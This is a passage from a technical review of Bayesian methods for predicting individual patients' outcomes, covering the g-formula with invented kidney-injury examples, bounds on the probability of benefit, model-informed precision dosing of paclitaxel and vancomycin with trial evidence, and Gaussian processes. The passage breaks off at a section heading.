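When a plan involves several treatments, $p(Y[a]\mid H,\omega)$ comes from the g-formula, the method that gave the correct answer in the invented HIV study. James Robins introduced it in 1986. Suppose a patient receives treatment $a_0$ at one visit and $a_1$ at the next, with a measurement $L$ in between. Then

$$p(Y[a_0,a_1]=y\mid H)=\sum_{\ell}p(y\mid H,a_0,\ell,a_1)\;p(\ell\mid H,a_0).$$

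If consistency, overlap and no unmeasured confounding hold at both visits, researchers can estimate both terms on the right side of the equation from the records. The term $p(\ell\mid H,a_0)$ is how often patients who received $a_0$ later had the measurement $\ell$. The other term describes the outcomes of patients who had that measurement and then received $a_1$.

In an invented example, a drug sometimes injures the kidneys, and the plan is to take it after both visits. The outcome is the percentage of kidney function lost within a year. Of the patients with a given history who start the drug, 40% have a kidney injury before the second visit. Those who continue the drug after an injury lose 30% of their kidney function on average, and those who continue it without one lose 10%. The plan's mean loss is

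$$0.4\times 30+0.6\times 10=18.$$

Averaging over the patients who took the drug both times can give a different answer. Suppose that, of 100 patients who start it, all 60 without an injury continue, but doctors let only 15 of the 40 with an injury continue. Only 20% of the 75 who continue have an injury, and the average loss across all 75 is 14. The g-formula uses 40% because that is how often starting the drug leads to an injury, whatever doctors do afterwards.

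For longer plans, *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) writes the g-formula as a chain of one-step predictions. Each step predicts the patient's next state from the history and the planned treatment, then adds the treatment and the predicted state to the history. Ten yes-or-no measurements at each of ten visits already give $2^{100}$ possible paths, so in practice a computer simulates a sample of them.

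*Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation* (2026) works backwards instead. In the kidney example, a first regression would predict a loss of 30 or 10 for each of the 100 patients who started the drug, as if all had continued. Averaging those predictions gives 18 again. This avoids modelling the measurements, but it gives only one average at a time, whereas simulated paths give the whole distribution.

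### Adding uncertainty about the parameters

The calculation so far treats the 40%, the 30 and the 10 as exact. Keil, Daza and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian approach to the g-formula*, let them vary over the posterior. For a single patient, their algorithm amounts to the following:

1. Choose a model for each later measurement and one for the outcome, give their parameters priors, and compute the posterior.
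2. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior.
3. Starting from the patient's history, set the treatment to the one in the plan and draw the next measurement. Add both to the history, and continue until it is time to draw the outcome.
4. Return to step 2, several thousand times.

Keil and colleagues simulate from the histories of a whole study population because they want to estimate average effects. Predicting one patient's outcome requires starting every simulation from that patient's own history.

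The algorithm needs no model of how doctors chose treatments. The likelihood is a product of separate factors for the outcomes, the treatments and the measurements. If the priors for their parameters are independent, the treatment factor does not affect the rest of the posterior. (The method still assumes no unmeasured confounding, so doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment matter as much as before.)

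Here are five draws for the kidney example. In each, losses vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 8 after an injury and 4 otherwise.

| Draw | Risk of injury | Mean loss with injury | Mean loss without | Plan's mean loss | One simulated patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30 | 10 | 18.0 | No injury, loses 7 |
| 2 | 30% | 34 | 9 | 16.5 | Injury, loses 39 |
| 3 | 50% | 28 | 11 | 19.5 | Injury, loses 24 |
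| 4 | 45% | 32 | 10 | 19.9 | No injury, loses 12 |
| 5 | 35% | 26 | 10 | 15.6 | No injury, loses 10 |

The plan's mean loss averages 17.9 over the five draws, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With thousands of draws, the middle 95% of that column would be a credible interval for the mean. The last column would likewise give the prediction interval, which is far wider. Within a draw, outcomes have a standard deviation of about 11.4, mostly because some patients have an injury and others do not. Including the uncertainty in the mean raises this only to 11.6. More training records would reduce only the uncertainty in the mean, so they would barely narrow the prediction for this patient.

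Comparing two plans works best when both use the same parameter draw. A draw that exaggerates kidney damage in general will do so under both plans, and much of that error cancels in the difference.

A credible interval for the mean requires many simulated patients per draw. Oganisian (2025), in *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Computation*, criticises Keil and colleagues for simulating only as many patients as there were in the study. In the kidney example, simulating 25 patients per draw would add random error to each mean with a standard deviation of 2.3, larger than the 1.7 from uncertainty about the parameters, and make the credible interval about 70% too wide. With 1,000 simulated patients, the number in a later version of Keil and colleagues' code, that standard deviation falls to 0.4.

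The same approach can handle visits at irregular times. *A Bayesian framework for cost-effectiveness analysis with time-varying treatment decisions* (Fernández-Morales, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applies it to radiotherapy after surgery for womb cancer. For each simulated patient, the computer draws the time until the next medical visit or death, then her condition at that visit, including whether she has recovered enough for radiotherapy. The plan determines her treatment, the computer draws the cost, and the cycle repeats until she dies. Because survival and cost are simulated for the same patients, the method can also describe how the two are related. To keep the models manageable, Fernández-Morales and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the current and previous visits.

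### Why average measurements are not enough

Keil and colleagues mention a possible variant that saves work by replacing each later measurement, and also the final outcome, with its expected value. This is harmless for the final outcome if only the plan's mean is of interest, but for the measurements in between it can cause errors in several ways.

In the first draw above, the shortcut would give every patient 0.4 of a kidney injury. The mean loss would still be 18, because the calculation is linear. But every simulated patient would be centred on a loss of 18, while most real patients lose about 10 or about 30. With normal distributions around each mean, the chance of losing more than 25% of kidney function is 29% under proper simulation but only 12% under the shortcut, even if the shortcut uses the correct average variance around the mean.

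The mean is also wrong if the outcome model is nonlinear. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of having an injury, and the risk of death is 50% with the injury and 5% without it. The average risk is then $0.4\times 50\%+0.6\times 5\%=23\%$. A logistic regression given 0.4 as the value for injury would return 15%, because it interpolates between the two risks on the log-odds scale.

Many sensible treatment plans are rules, such as "stop the drug after a kidney injury". A computer can apply this rule to simulated patients who each either have an injury or don't, but it can't sensibly apply the rule to an average patient whose value for kidney injury is 0.4.

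### What priors do when data are sparse

Suppose that only four patients in the records stayed on the drug after an injury, and none of them died. The best-fitting risk of death is 0%, which is implausible. A prior equivalent to five additional patients, two of whom died, changes the estimate to $(0+2)/(4+5)=22\%$. With 400 patients and no deaths, the same prior would give 0.5%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the prior when there are four patients, and entirely on it when there are none, unless the model borrows information from other kinds of patients.

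Keil and colleagues tested how much this helps in simulated studies with two treatment decisions and a measurement in between that responded to the earlier treatment. They compared their method with the standard g-formula, which has no priors, on 1,000 data sets of each kind. The target was the difference in risk between always and never being treated. These are the results when the true difference was 0.20:

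| People in the study | Average error, standard | Average error, Bayesian | Coverage, standard | Coverage, Bayesian | Bayesian error measure as a share of standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 90% | 98% | 0.56 |
| 60 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 93% | 96% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 95% | 97% | 0.96 |

Coverage here is the share of 95% intervals that contained the true risk difference, so it doesn't measure how well the method predicts individual outcomes. The error measure adds each method's own estimated variance to its squared error. The Bayesian method's advantage is somewhat larger on squared error alone, where the ratio is about 0.44 for 20 people.

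The priors made the estimates steadier and pulled them towards zero. With 20 people, they made the estimated effect almost a third smaller than the true effect on average, even though they gave 95% probability to odds ratios anywhere between 1/30 and 30. In another set of simulations, where the treatment had a correlation of 0.98 with another variable in the model, the priors pulled the average estimate 0.11 below the true difference of 0.20. Every Bayesian interval still contained the true difference because the intervals were so wide. Oganisian suggests that the limited number of simulated patients per draw may have contributed to the high coverage in small studies.

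The simulations make a good case for using priors in small studies, or in large ones where the relevant combinations of history and treatment are rare. Most of the gain from the priors had disappeared by the time a study had 100 people. Priors centred on no effect also have an obvious advantage in the half of the simulations with no effect.

Keil and colleagues also applied the method to tobacco smoke in the homes of children in New York. They had 404 mothers and infants in the cohort, but only 69 of the children attended all three follow-up visits. The outcome was body mass index (BMI), measured in standard deviations from the norm for the child's age and sex. The computer simulated physical activity and BMI from visit to visit, as if every child had always been exposed to smoke and then as if none ever had. The estimated differences in mean BMI were:

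| Average age | Difference, always minus never exposed | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | −0.14 to 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.42 | −0.22 to 1.05 |
| 7 | 0.36 | −0.49 to 1.21 |

The interval is almost twice as wide at age 7 as at age 5. All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect of smoke at any age. Using a prior of a different shape in the BMI model changed the differences by less than 0.03. The 335 children who missed at least one visit are probably a bigger concern than the prior, because the analysis assumes that their absence does not bias the result.

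Priors also do not correct errors in the form of the models. Keil and colleagues describe one such error, the g-null paradox. When a treatment has no effect, simple models for the measurements and the outcome often cannot both be correct, and together they imply a small false effect. With enough data, the posterior concentrates around that effect. Keil and colleagues say that nobody knows how much this matters in studies of realistic size.

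### The chance that this patient benefits

With a correct model, these methods can give separate distributions for a patient's outcome under plan $a$ and under plan $b$, but not the chance that this patient would do better under $a$ than under $b$. That chance depends on how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person, and no record shows one person under both plans. As *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) explains, randomising the treatment does not solve this problem, because each participant still receives only one treatment.

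Suppose that 70 of 100 patients with the same history would survive under plan $a$ and 60 under plan $b$. All the rows of this table agree with those figures:

| How the outcomes go together | Survive under both | Survive only under $a$ | Survive only under $b$ | Die under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As closely as possible | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Odds ratio of 5 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Independently | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 |
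| As oppositely as possible | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

So the chance that a patient needs plan $a$ to survive could be anything from 10% to 40%, and the chance that plan $a$ would kill someone whom plan $b$ would save could be anything from 0% to 30%. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the chances of survival under the two plans, the general bounds on benefit are

$$\max(0,\,p_a-p_b)\;\le\;P(Y[a]=1,\,Y[b]=0)\;\le\;\min(p_a,\,1-p_b).$$

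They meet only if the outcome under one of the plans is certain. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) derives the same condition. A more detailed history can therefore help if it makes outcomes more predictable.

When the data can only bound a quantity, adding more patients of the same kind does not bring the bounds closer together. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) includes a simulation in which the lower bound on one such quantity is 0. The estimated upper bound was 0.265 with 100 observations and 0.275 with 10,000, although the larger sample made the estimate much more precise.

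A Bayesian analysis will still produce a single figure for the chance of benefit, if someone supplies a prior for how the outcomes go together. Klausch, van de Ven and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Bayesian Optimal Treatment Regimes for Dichotomous Outcomes using Observational Data*, describe this association by an odds ratio $\phi$, as in the table. The posterior then splits into three factors:

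$$p(p_a,p_b,\phi\mid\mathcal D)=p(p_a\mid\mathcal D)\;p(p_b\mid\mathcal D)\;p(\phi).$$

The last factor is the prior. Part of the width and position of a posterior for the chance of benefit will therefore always come from an assumption that the data cannot correct, even though the posterior may look as if it came from the data alone.

With continuous outcomes the range can be wider still. Suppose drug $a$ lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg more than drug $b$ on average, and outcomes under each drug have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (Li, Ding and Mealli, 2022) gives a model in which the two potential outcomes are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. Under that model, the chance that $a$ works better for a given patient is 67% if $\rho=0$ and 92% if $\rho=0.9$, and it ranges from 62% to 100% over all possible correlations. This range still depends on joint normality.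 If we know only the two separate distributions, the kind of bound in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) gives a range of about 25% to 100%.

A programmer can easily assume a correlation by accident when simulating a patient's outcome under each drug. Drawing fresh random numbers for each drug and counting how often $a$ does better gives 67%, the figure for $\rho=0$. Reusing the same random numbers for both drugs gives 100%. The 67% is correct as the chance that a random patient on $a$ does better than a *different* random patient on $b$. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) distinguishes this chance from the probability of individual benefit.

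According to *A Bayesian factor analysis model for non-randomised staggered designs* (2025), Bayesian methods for treatment effects in time series usually assume, for convenience, that potential outcomes under different treatments are independent. Trying other correlations takes little computation because it doesn't require a new posterior. But plans with many decisions involve too many correlations to try. As Oganisian points out, $K$ yes-or-no decisions give each patient $2^K$ potential outcomes, or 1,024 for ten decisions. No trial could test an assumption about how these outcomes are related, even in principle.

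None of this affects a choice based on expected outcomes or on the risk under each plan, because those depend on the two distributions separately. It matters if the choice depends on whether a treatment was *necessary*. Klausch and colleagues studied 277 patients in Amsterdam with throat cancer, who had received radiotherapy either alone or with chemotherapy. They wanted to penalise chemotherapy for patients who would have had the same three-year outcome without it, but not for those whose lives it saved. Let $c$ be the harm of unnecessary chemotherapy as a fraction of the harm of an avoidable death, and $b$ the chance that the patient would survive only with chemotherapy. Their rule then recommends chemotherapy when

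$$\text{gain in survival probability}\;>\;c\,(1-b).$$

With $c=0.25$, the rule gave chemotherapy to 13.4% of the patients, compared with the 55.2% who had actually received it. The model estimated average survival at 72.5% under the rule and 72.8% under the care they received. The comparison with actual care makes the rule look slightly better than it is. A rule that only maximised survival, ignoring the burden of chemotherapy, reached an estimated 75.9%, so the model estimates about three more deaths per hundred patients with $c=0.25$. Klausch and colleagues want the result replicated in larger samples.

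They then varied the odds ratio $\phi$ from about 1/20 to 20, and only 4.7% of the recommendations changed. So few changed because the unidentified $b$ is multiplied by $c$, which means it shifts the threshold by only a few percentage points. If survival is 70% with chemotherapy and 60% without, the gain is 10 points and the threshold lies between 15 and 22.5, so the recommendation is against chemotherapy whatever $b$ is. If survival without chemotherapy is instead 52%, the gain is 18 points and the threshold lies between 13 and 20.5, so the recommendation depends on an association that cannot be estimated from any data.

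## What does a single best fit miss in drug dosing?

Hospitals already use Bayesian predictions to choose doses of some drugs, chiefly antibiotics. Software predicts the drug's concentration in a patient's blood at different doses and updates the prediction after each blood test. It has typically used a single best-fitting set of parameters for the patient, so, like many risk scores, it makes the plug-in error of treating estimates as exact. It also gives no probability for rare, dangerous reactions.

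### From a population to one patient

Pharmacologists call the method *model-informed precision dosing*, and *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026) describes it as the standard model-based way to fit a dose to an individual. It starts from equations for what the body does to the drug. The simplest one treats the body as a tank of volume $V$ that is cleared of the drug at a rate $CL$, the *clearance*. After an injection of dose $D$, the concentration at time $t$ is

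$$C(t)=\frac{D}{V}\,e^{-CL\,t/V}.$$

*Hierarchical Bayesian estimation for continual learning during model-informed precision dosing* (Thoma, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation with a volume of 20 litres. A patient with a clearance of 5 litres per hour gets rid of half the drug in 2.8 hours, while a patient with a clearance of 2 litres per hour needs 6.9 hours. Total exposure, the area under the concentration curve (AUC), is $D/CL$, so the same dose exposes the second patient to 2.5 times as much drug.

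A new patient's clearance is unknown, but earlier trials show how much clearance varies from person to person. The software uses that variation as a prior for the patient's own parameters, $\theta$, and updates it with the patient's measurements $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The posterior, $p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)$, describes one patient rather than a whole population, as the posterior for $\omega$ did. Uncertainty about $\theta$ comes from differences between patients with the same history, so it counts as outcome uncertainty. More blood tests would reduce it, because they add to this patient's history.

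The dose is an input to the equations, so the software can make predictions for doses the patient has never had. These predictions are only as accurate as the equations' description of how the body responds to such doses.

The *maximum a posteriori* (*MAP*) *estimate* is the value of $\theta$ at which the posterior is highest (*Frequentist and Bayesian population pharmacometrics*, 2026). In *Bayesian data assimilation to support informed decision-making in individualised chemotherapy*, Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2019) wrote that dosing tools typically based their forecasts on this estimate alone, and set out to show what such forecasts leave out.

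### The most probable parameters and the most probable outcome

One might expect the most probable parameters to predict the most probable outcome. In general they don't. Let $\psi=T(\theta)$ be an outcome that the equations compute from a single parameter, such as a patient's lowest neutrophil count after chemotherapy. Suppose $T$ is increasing, and let $g$ be its inverse, so that $\theta=g(\psi)$. The probability that $\theta$ lies in some small interval must equal the probability that $\psi$ lies in the matching interval. If $T$ squeezes the interval, the same probability covers less ground and the density rises. This gives

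$$p_\Psi(\psi)=p_\Theta(g(\psi))\,g'(\psi).$$

At the most probable outcome, the slope of this density is zero. Differentiating gives the slope as

$$p_\Theta'(g(\psi))\,g'(\psi)^2+p_\Theta(g(\psi))\,g''(\psi).$$

At the outcome predicted from the MAP estimate, the first term is zero because the posterior for $\theta$ has zero slope at its peak. The second term is zero only if $g$ has no curvature at the MAP estimate. So unless the outcome is a straight-line function of the parameter, the outcome's density usually peaks at a different value from the predicted one.

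In an invented example, a patient's posterior for the natural logarithm of the lowest neutrophil count is normal, with a mean corresponding to a count of 1.0 billion cells per litre and a standard deviation of 0.5. The most probable logarithm corresponds to a count of 1.0, but the most probable *count* is $e^{-0.25}\approx 0.78$. The probability of a count below 0.5 is 8%.

For the same reason, the MAP estimate depends partly on the scale the programmer chooses. In the model that Maier and colleagues use for the cancer drug docetaxel, the prior for the strength of the drug's effect is log-normal with a median of 15.6. Before any blood test, the most probable value is 13.8 if the programmer maximises the probability density of the parameter and 15.6 if they maximise the density of its logarithm.

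The misplaced peak seems to me a lesser problem than the missing tail, because a doctor doesn't particularly need the most probable count. In the example, 1.0 is the median, which is a sensible forecast. But a doctor couldn't learn about the 8% from either 1.0 or 0.78.

In 100 simulated patients, Maier and colleagues found that point forecasts from the full posterior were more accurate than MAP forecasts early in the treatment cycle. Both improved as measurements came in.

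### Choosing a dose of paclitaxel

Their main example is paclitaxel, another cancer drug. In the model, dividing cells in the bone marrow mature through several stages into circulating neutrophils. The drug slows this division in proportion to its concentration, and the strength of the effect varies by roughly 45% between patients. A falling neutrophil count speeds the division up again. The model also includes a pool of stem cells that repeated treatment depletes, so neutrophil counts fall lower with each cycle.

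Oncologists grade the fall in neutrophils from 0 (none) to 4 (a count below 0.5, which risks life-threatening infection). Grade 0 is also undesirable. Patients whose counts never fall tend to do worse, perhaps because their dose is too low to harm the tumour.

Maier and colleagues simulated a patient who had received two three-week cycles at the standard dose, with a neutrophil count every third day. They then compared four doses for the third cycle:

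| Dose | Probabilities from the full posterior | Forecast from the MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | Grade 4: more than 5% | Grade 2 |
| Standard | Grade 4: 8% | Grade 2 |
| 15% lower | Grade 0: 3%; grades 1–3: 96%; grade 4: 1% | Grade 1 |
| 30% lower | Grade 0: 15%; grades 1–2: 74%; grades 3–4: 11% | Grade 0 |

The MAP forecast is the same for the standard dose and the higher one, and it doesn't show the 8% risk. For the lowest dose it is misleading, because it predicts grade 0, an ineffective treatment, which has a probability of only 15%.

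If the oncologist accepts at most a 10% chance of an ineffective dose and a 5% chance of grade 4, only one of the four options, the 15% reduction, qualifies. An oncologist who also wants to avoid grade 3 might prefer the 30% reduction. The posterior gives the risks of each option but doesn't determine which is right.

It can also predict timing. If this patient reached grade 4 at the standard dose, the most probable day would be day 12 (68%), which suggests when to schedule an extra blood test. The chance of spending a day or more in grade 4 is below 7%, and the patient would almost certainly recover in time for the fourth cycle.

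### Four ways to approximate the posterior

The posterior for a model like this has no exact formula. Maier and colleagues compared four ways to approximate it. These are easier to follow with the one-tank equation. Suppose a patient receives 100 micromoles of a drug, the volume is 20 litres, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. The computer draws four possible clearances from the prior. The measured concentrations in the patient's blood are then 1.5 micromoles per litre after 5 hours and 0.5 after 10 hours.

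| Clearance (litres per hour) | Predicted at 5 hours | Weight after the first test | Predicted at 10 hours | Weight after both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.03 | 4% | 1.84 | <0.1% |
| 4 | 1.84 | 53% | 0.68 | 92% |
| 6 | 1.12 | 41% | 0.25 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.68 | 2% | 0.09 | <0.1% |

*Importance resampling* draws parameters from the prior, weights each draw by how well it predicts the measurements, and then resamples the draws in proportion to their weights. The result is a sample from the posterior. When a new measurement arrives, the procedure starts again from the beginning. It needs many draws if the patient is unusual, because few draws from the prior will fit that patient's measurements.

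A *particle filter* uses the same weights but keeps them from one test to the next. Each draw, or particle, carries its parameters, its weight and the current state of the simulated body. After a new test, the filter runs the equations forward only from the previous test, then multiplies each old weight by how well that particle fits the new measurement. This update changes the 53% in the table to 92%.

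But a few particles soon carry nearly all the weight. The effective number of particles is $1/\sum_s w_s^2$, where $w_s$ are the weights. In the table, it falls from 4 to 2.2 after the first test and to 1.2 after the second. Maier and colleagues resample when the effective number drops below half the original number, then nudge each copy's parameter values at random so that the copies differ. Large nudges exaggerate the uncertainty, while very small ones leave the filter with too few distinct parameter values.

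*Markov chain Monte Carlo* takes a random walk through the possible parameters. At each step it proposes a nearby position and moves there if the posterior density is higher. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the proposed position's density to the current one's. (Lopsided proposals require a correction to this ratio.) In the long run, the share of time the walk spends in a region equals the region's posterior probability. With many measurements the posterior becomes narrow, so most proposals drawn straight from the prior are rejected. Maier and colleagues therefore adapted the step size to the previous posterior, but each new measurement still requires a new walk.

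The *normal approximation* starts from the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$ and measures how sharply the log posterior curves there:

$$p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\approx\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\theta,\;\Big[-\tfrac{d^2}{d\theta^2}\log p(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\Big]^{-1}_{\theta=\hat\theta}\right).$$

A sharp peak in the posterior gives the normal approximation a small variance. The approximation works well when data are plentiful, but it is always symmetrical, and the posterior for the drug's effect was skewed. As a result, some of its draws were negative, which is impossible for this effect, and it understated one simulated patient's risk of grade 4. Replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one widened the intervals but overstated the chance of grade 0. Variational inference, a common shortcut for neural networks, can make similar errors if it fits too simple a distribution.

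Maier and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy by giving each 1,000 draws and using a million draws as the reference. Importance resampling and the particle filter came closest to the reference probabilities of the grades, and the normal approximation was furthest away. The particle filter was also the fastest to update, and its update time hardly rose over six cycles. The other methods slowed down because they had to reprocess a growing record and estimate extra parameters for every cycle. The difference in speed probably matters little with a blood test every third day, but it could matter for wearable devices that report continuously.

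### When the population model is wrong

Maier and colleagues simulated all of these patients and analysed them with the same model. Their experiments therefore test how well each method approximates the posterior, but provide little evidence about how well the posterior describes real patients. If real bone marrow doesn't behave as the equations predict, the 8% could be badly wrong no matter how many draws the computer takes.

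They also held the population parameters fixed at their estimates from earlier trials, which is another plug-in prediction, this time at the population level. Thoma and colleagues point out that people in trials tend to be more alike than patients in ordinary care, so the first doses can be biased until there are enough blood test results.

Their remedy is to put a prior on the population parameters $\omega$ as well, so that each patient's data improve the prior for the next:

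$$p(\omega\mid \mathbf y_1,\dots,\mathbf y_N)\propto p(\omega)\prod_{i=1}^N\int p(\mathbf y_i\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\omega)\,d\theta,$$

where $\mathbf y_i$ are the measurements of patient $i$. They tested this on simulated patients whose median clearance was 2 litres per hour, although the prior was centred on 5. A doctor who relied on that prior would give the typical patient 2.5 times the intended exposure.

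The most reliable algorithm, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, recovered the true population values in every scenario where it ran. With 100 patients and two blood tests each, it took 93 minutes. A new particle filter took 20 seconds, but with so few tests per patient its posterior was somewhat too narrow. A third method, which forces the posterior into a standard shape, gave biased estimates and too narrow a posterior when data were sparse. Both methods therefore understated the uncertainty when doctors most need an accurate interval.

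### Vancomycin in hospitals

Most published experience concerns vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections with Gram-positive bacteria. Too little may fail to cure the infection, and too much can injure the kidneys. The usual target is a 24-hour AUC between 400 and 600 mg·h/L. Gundlach, Surat and colleagues (2025) report in *Implementation of Pathogen Independent Model Informed Precision AUC-based Dosing of Vancomycin* that a 2020 US guideline recommends Bayesian software for vancomycin in infections with the resistant bacterium MRSA. Their hospital in Würzburg uses the method for all intravenous vancomycin.

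Alghamdi (2026), in *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, found 15 studies of routine use, 11 of them on vancomycin. Hospitals mostly used the dosing software to adjust doses after a blood test, often with pharmacists interpreting the results. One reviewer selected the studies and did not formally assess their risk of bias, so the review is better evidence of how hospitals use the method than of how well it works.

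An interval would show these doctors differences between patients that a single predicted AUC hides. Suppose the software predicts an AUC of 490 for three patients, each with log-normal uncertainty. For a patient whose standard deviation is 0.4 on the log scale, the chance that the AUC is between 400 and 600 is only 39%. It is 69% for a patient with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 96% for one with 0.1.

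It is unclear how many current tools display more than a single best-fit forecast. Maier and colleagues made their remark about MAP forecasts in 2019, and they already knew of one group that had computed ranges for drug monitoring. Alghamdi's review recorded the drugs, software and patients in each study, but not whether the software showed the uncertainty in its forecasts.

The value of blood tests is clearer in *Individualization of piperacillin dosage based on therapeutic drug monitoring*, a retrospective analysis of 80 courses of another antibiotic. Doses based on the prior alone would have put an estimated 29% of patients in the target range, slightly fewer than the 32% expected if everyone had received the same dose. Updating after one blood test would have raised this to 83%, and after two tests to 94%. The doctors' own adjustments reached 55%. The prior was off-centre as well as wide,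 since doses based on it would have given a median concentration of 42 mg/L before the next dose, above the target of 8 to 32 mg/L.

The choice of population model matters too. Hughes, Tong and Hughes (2025) report in *Improved Vancomycin Target Attainment Following a Quasi-Experimental Change in Pharmacokinetic Model* that more patients reached the target after the dosing software's default model changed, though all three work for the company that sells the software. Other groups average over several models. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* cites a piperacillin study of 561 critically ill patients in which this approach reached the target in more than 77% of patients after one test and more than 90% after two.

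Even an updated prediction can be far off. In *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin and amikacin in critically ill neonates*, the average error for vancomycin was 5.47 mg/L, which is larger than the 5 mg/L width of the standard target range for children on intermittent infusions (10 to 15 mg/L). Still, more of the newborns reached their target exposure with model-informed dosing than with conventional monitoring.

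### Did patients do better?

Randomised trials show that Bayesian dosing gets more patients into the target range, but have not shown that it improves patients' health. *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) reports a Belgian trial with 155 patients on general wards. Between 48 and 72 hours after starting treatment, 72.4% of patients given Bayesian dosing were in the target range, compared with 47.3% under standard care. Seven patients in each group developed new or worsening kidney injury.

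Part of the improvement may have come from a better target rather than from the Bayesian updating. During a continuous infusion, the 24-hour AUC is 24 times the steady concentration. For 47 of the 78 standard-care patients, doctors aimed for a concentration of 25 to 30 mg/L, which corresponds to an AUC of 600 to 720, at or above the top of the trial's range. Of these patients, 37% were in range. For the other 31, doctors aimed for 20 to 25 mg/L, or an AUC of 480 to 600, and 61% were in range. Among patients in the Bayesian group who would have had that lower target, 68% were in range, which is not significantly different. This comparison was not planned and the groups are small, so it can't show how much the updating contributed.

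A larger trial in 314 critically ill children had similar results. *A multicentric, randomised controlled clinical trial* (De Cock, 2025) reports that 71.8% reached the target between 24 and 48 hours with Bayesian dosing and 53.9% without it. Kidney injury or death occurred in 12.4% with Bayesian dosing and 16.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.67, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.33). Three children died within 30 days in the Bayesian group and six in the other group. The median time to cure was nine days in both groups.

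These trials were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. If the true rates of kidney injury or death were 12.4% and 16.9%, a trial would need nearly 1,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many of the children also had little to gain from a more exact dose, because doctors had identified Gram-positive bacteria in only about 40% of them at the start.

Both trials used a model's estimate of AUC to determine whether a patient had reached the target. If the model's estimate of a patient's clearance is wrong, the same error can affect both the dose and the assessment of whether that dose reached the target, which would make the Bayesian group's results look better than they were. Giving the prior more weight in the estimates hardly changed either result, but this does not test for errors in the model's equations.

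Results for other antibiotics have been no more encouraging. The review *Assessment of the practical impact of adjusting beta-lactam dosages* describes two trials in intensive care. In DOLPHIN, with 388 patients, model-informed dosing did not shorten their stay. In Right Dose, Right Now, primary and secondary outcomes did not differ significantly between the 132 patients whose doses were calculated at the bedside and the 120 who received standard care.

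All four trials compared model-informed dosing with standard care. None compared doses chosen from the full posterior with doses chosen from the MAP estimate, so the case for using the full posterior in dosing still rests on mathematics and simulated patients.

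## How do Gaussian processes and tree ensembles express uncertainty?

Pharmacologists have equations for how a drug leaves the body, but there is no known equation for most outcomes, such as a patient's lung capacity over the next two years. Two kinds of flexible model can predict these outcomes without one. A *Gaussian process* assigns probabilities to whole curves, while *Bayesian additive regression trees* add up the predictions of many small decision trees.

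### A distribution over curves

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves $f(t)$ in which the values at any finite set of times are jointly normal. It is defined by a mean function $m(t)$, the expected curve before any measurements, and a covariance function $k(t,t')$, which determines how strongly the values at two times vary together. The covariance usually falls as the times move apart, so today's value tends to be closer to tomorrow's than to next year's.

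Suppose a patient has measurements $\mathbf y$ at times $t_1,\dots,t_n$, each with independent normal error of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances between those times, $\mathbf k_*$ the vector of their covariances with a new time $t_*$, and $\mathbf m$ the prior means at the measured times. The curve at $t_*$ is then normal with

$$\text{mean}=m(t_*)+\mathbf k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mathbf m),$$
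$$\text{variance}=k(t_*,t_*)-\mathbf k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k_*.$$

The mean starts from the prior and shifts according to how far the measurements were from their expected values. The variance starts from its prior value and falls by the amount the measurements explain. The variance for predicting a new *measurement* is larger by $\sigma^2$. *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes for Staggered-Adoption Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses the same step outside medicine to predict what would have happened without a policy.

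In an invented example, the woman with the lung disease has a predicted lung capacity, before any tests, of 70% of normal with a standard deviation of 10 points. The covariance between her capacity at times $t$ and $t'$, in months, is $100\,e^{-|t-t'|/12}$, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. Her measured capacity is 60% at month 0 and 56% at month 6.

| Month | Predicted capacity | 95% interval |
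|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 55–66 |
| 3 | 59 | 49–69 |
| 6 | 57 | 51–63 |
| 9 | 60 | 47–73 |
| 18 | 65 | 47–84 |
| 30 | 68 | 49–88 |

The interval is narrow at the two tests and wider between them. By month 30 it is almost as wide as the interval with no tests, 50 to 90. The model predicts recovery only because its prior mean is 70. A useful model of a progressive disease needs a prior mean that declines over time and responds to treatment.

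Once the covariance function is fixed, the width of the interval depends only on when the tests took place, because the measurements $\mathbf y$ do not appear in the variance formula. A patient with erratic results therefore gets the same width as one with steady results who was tested at the same times.

### The Counterfactual Gaussian Process

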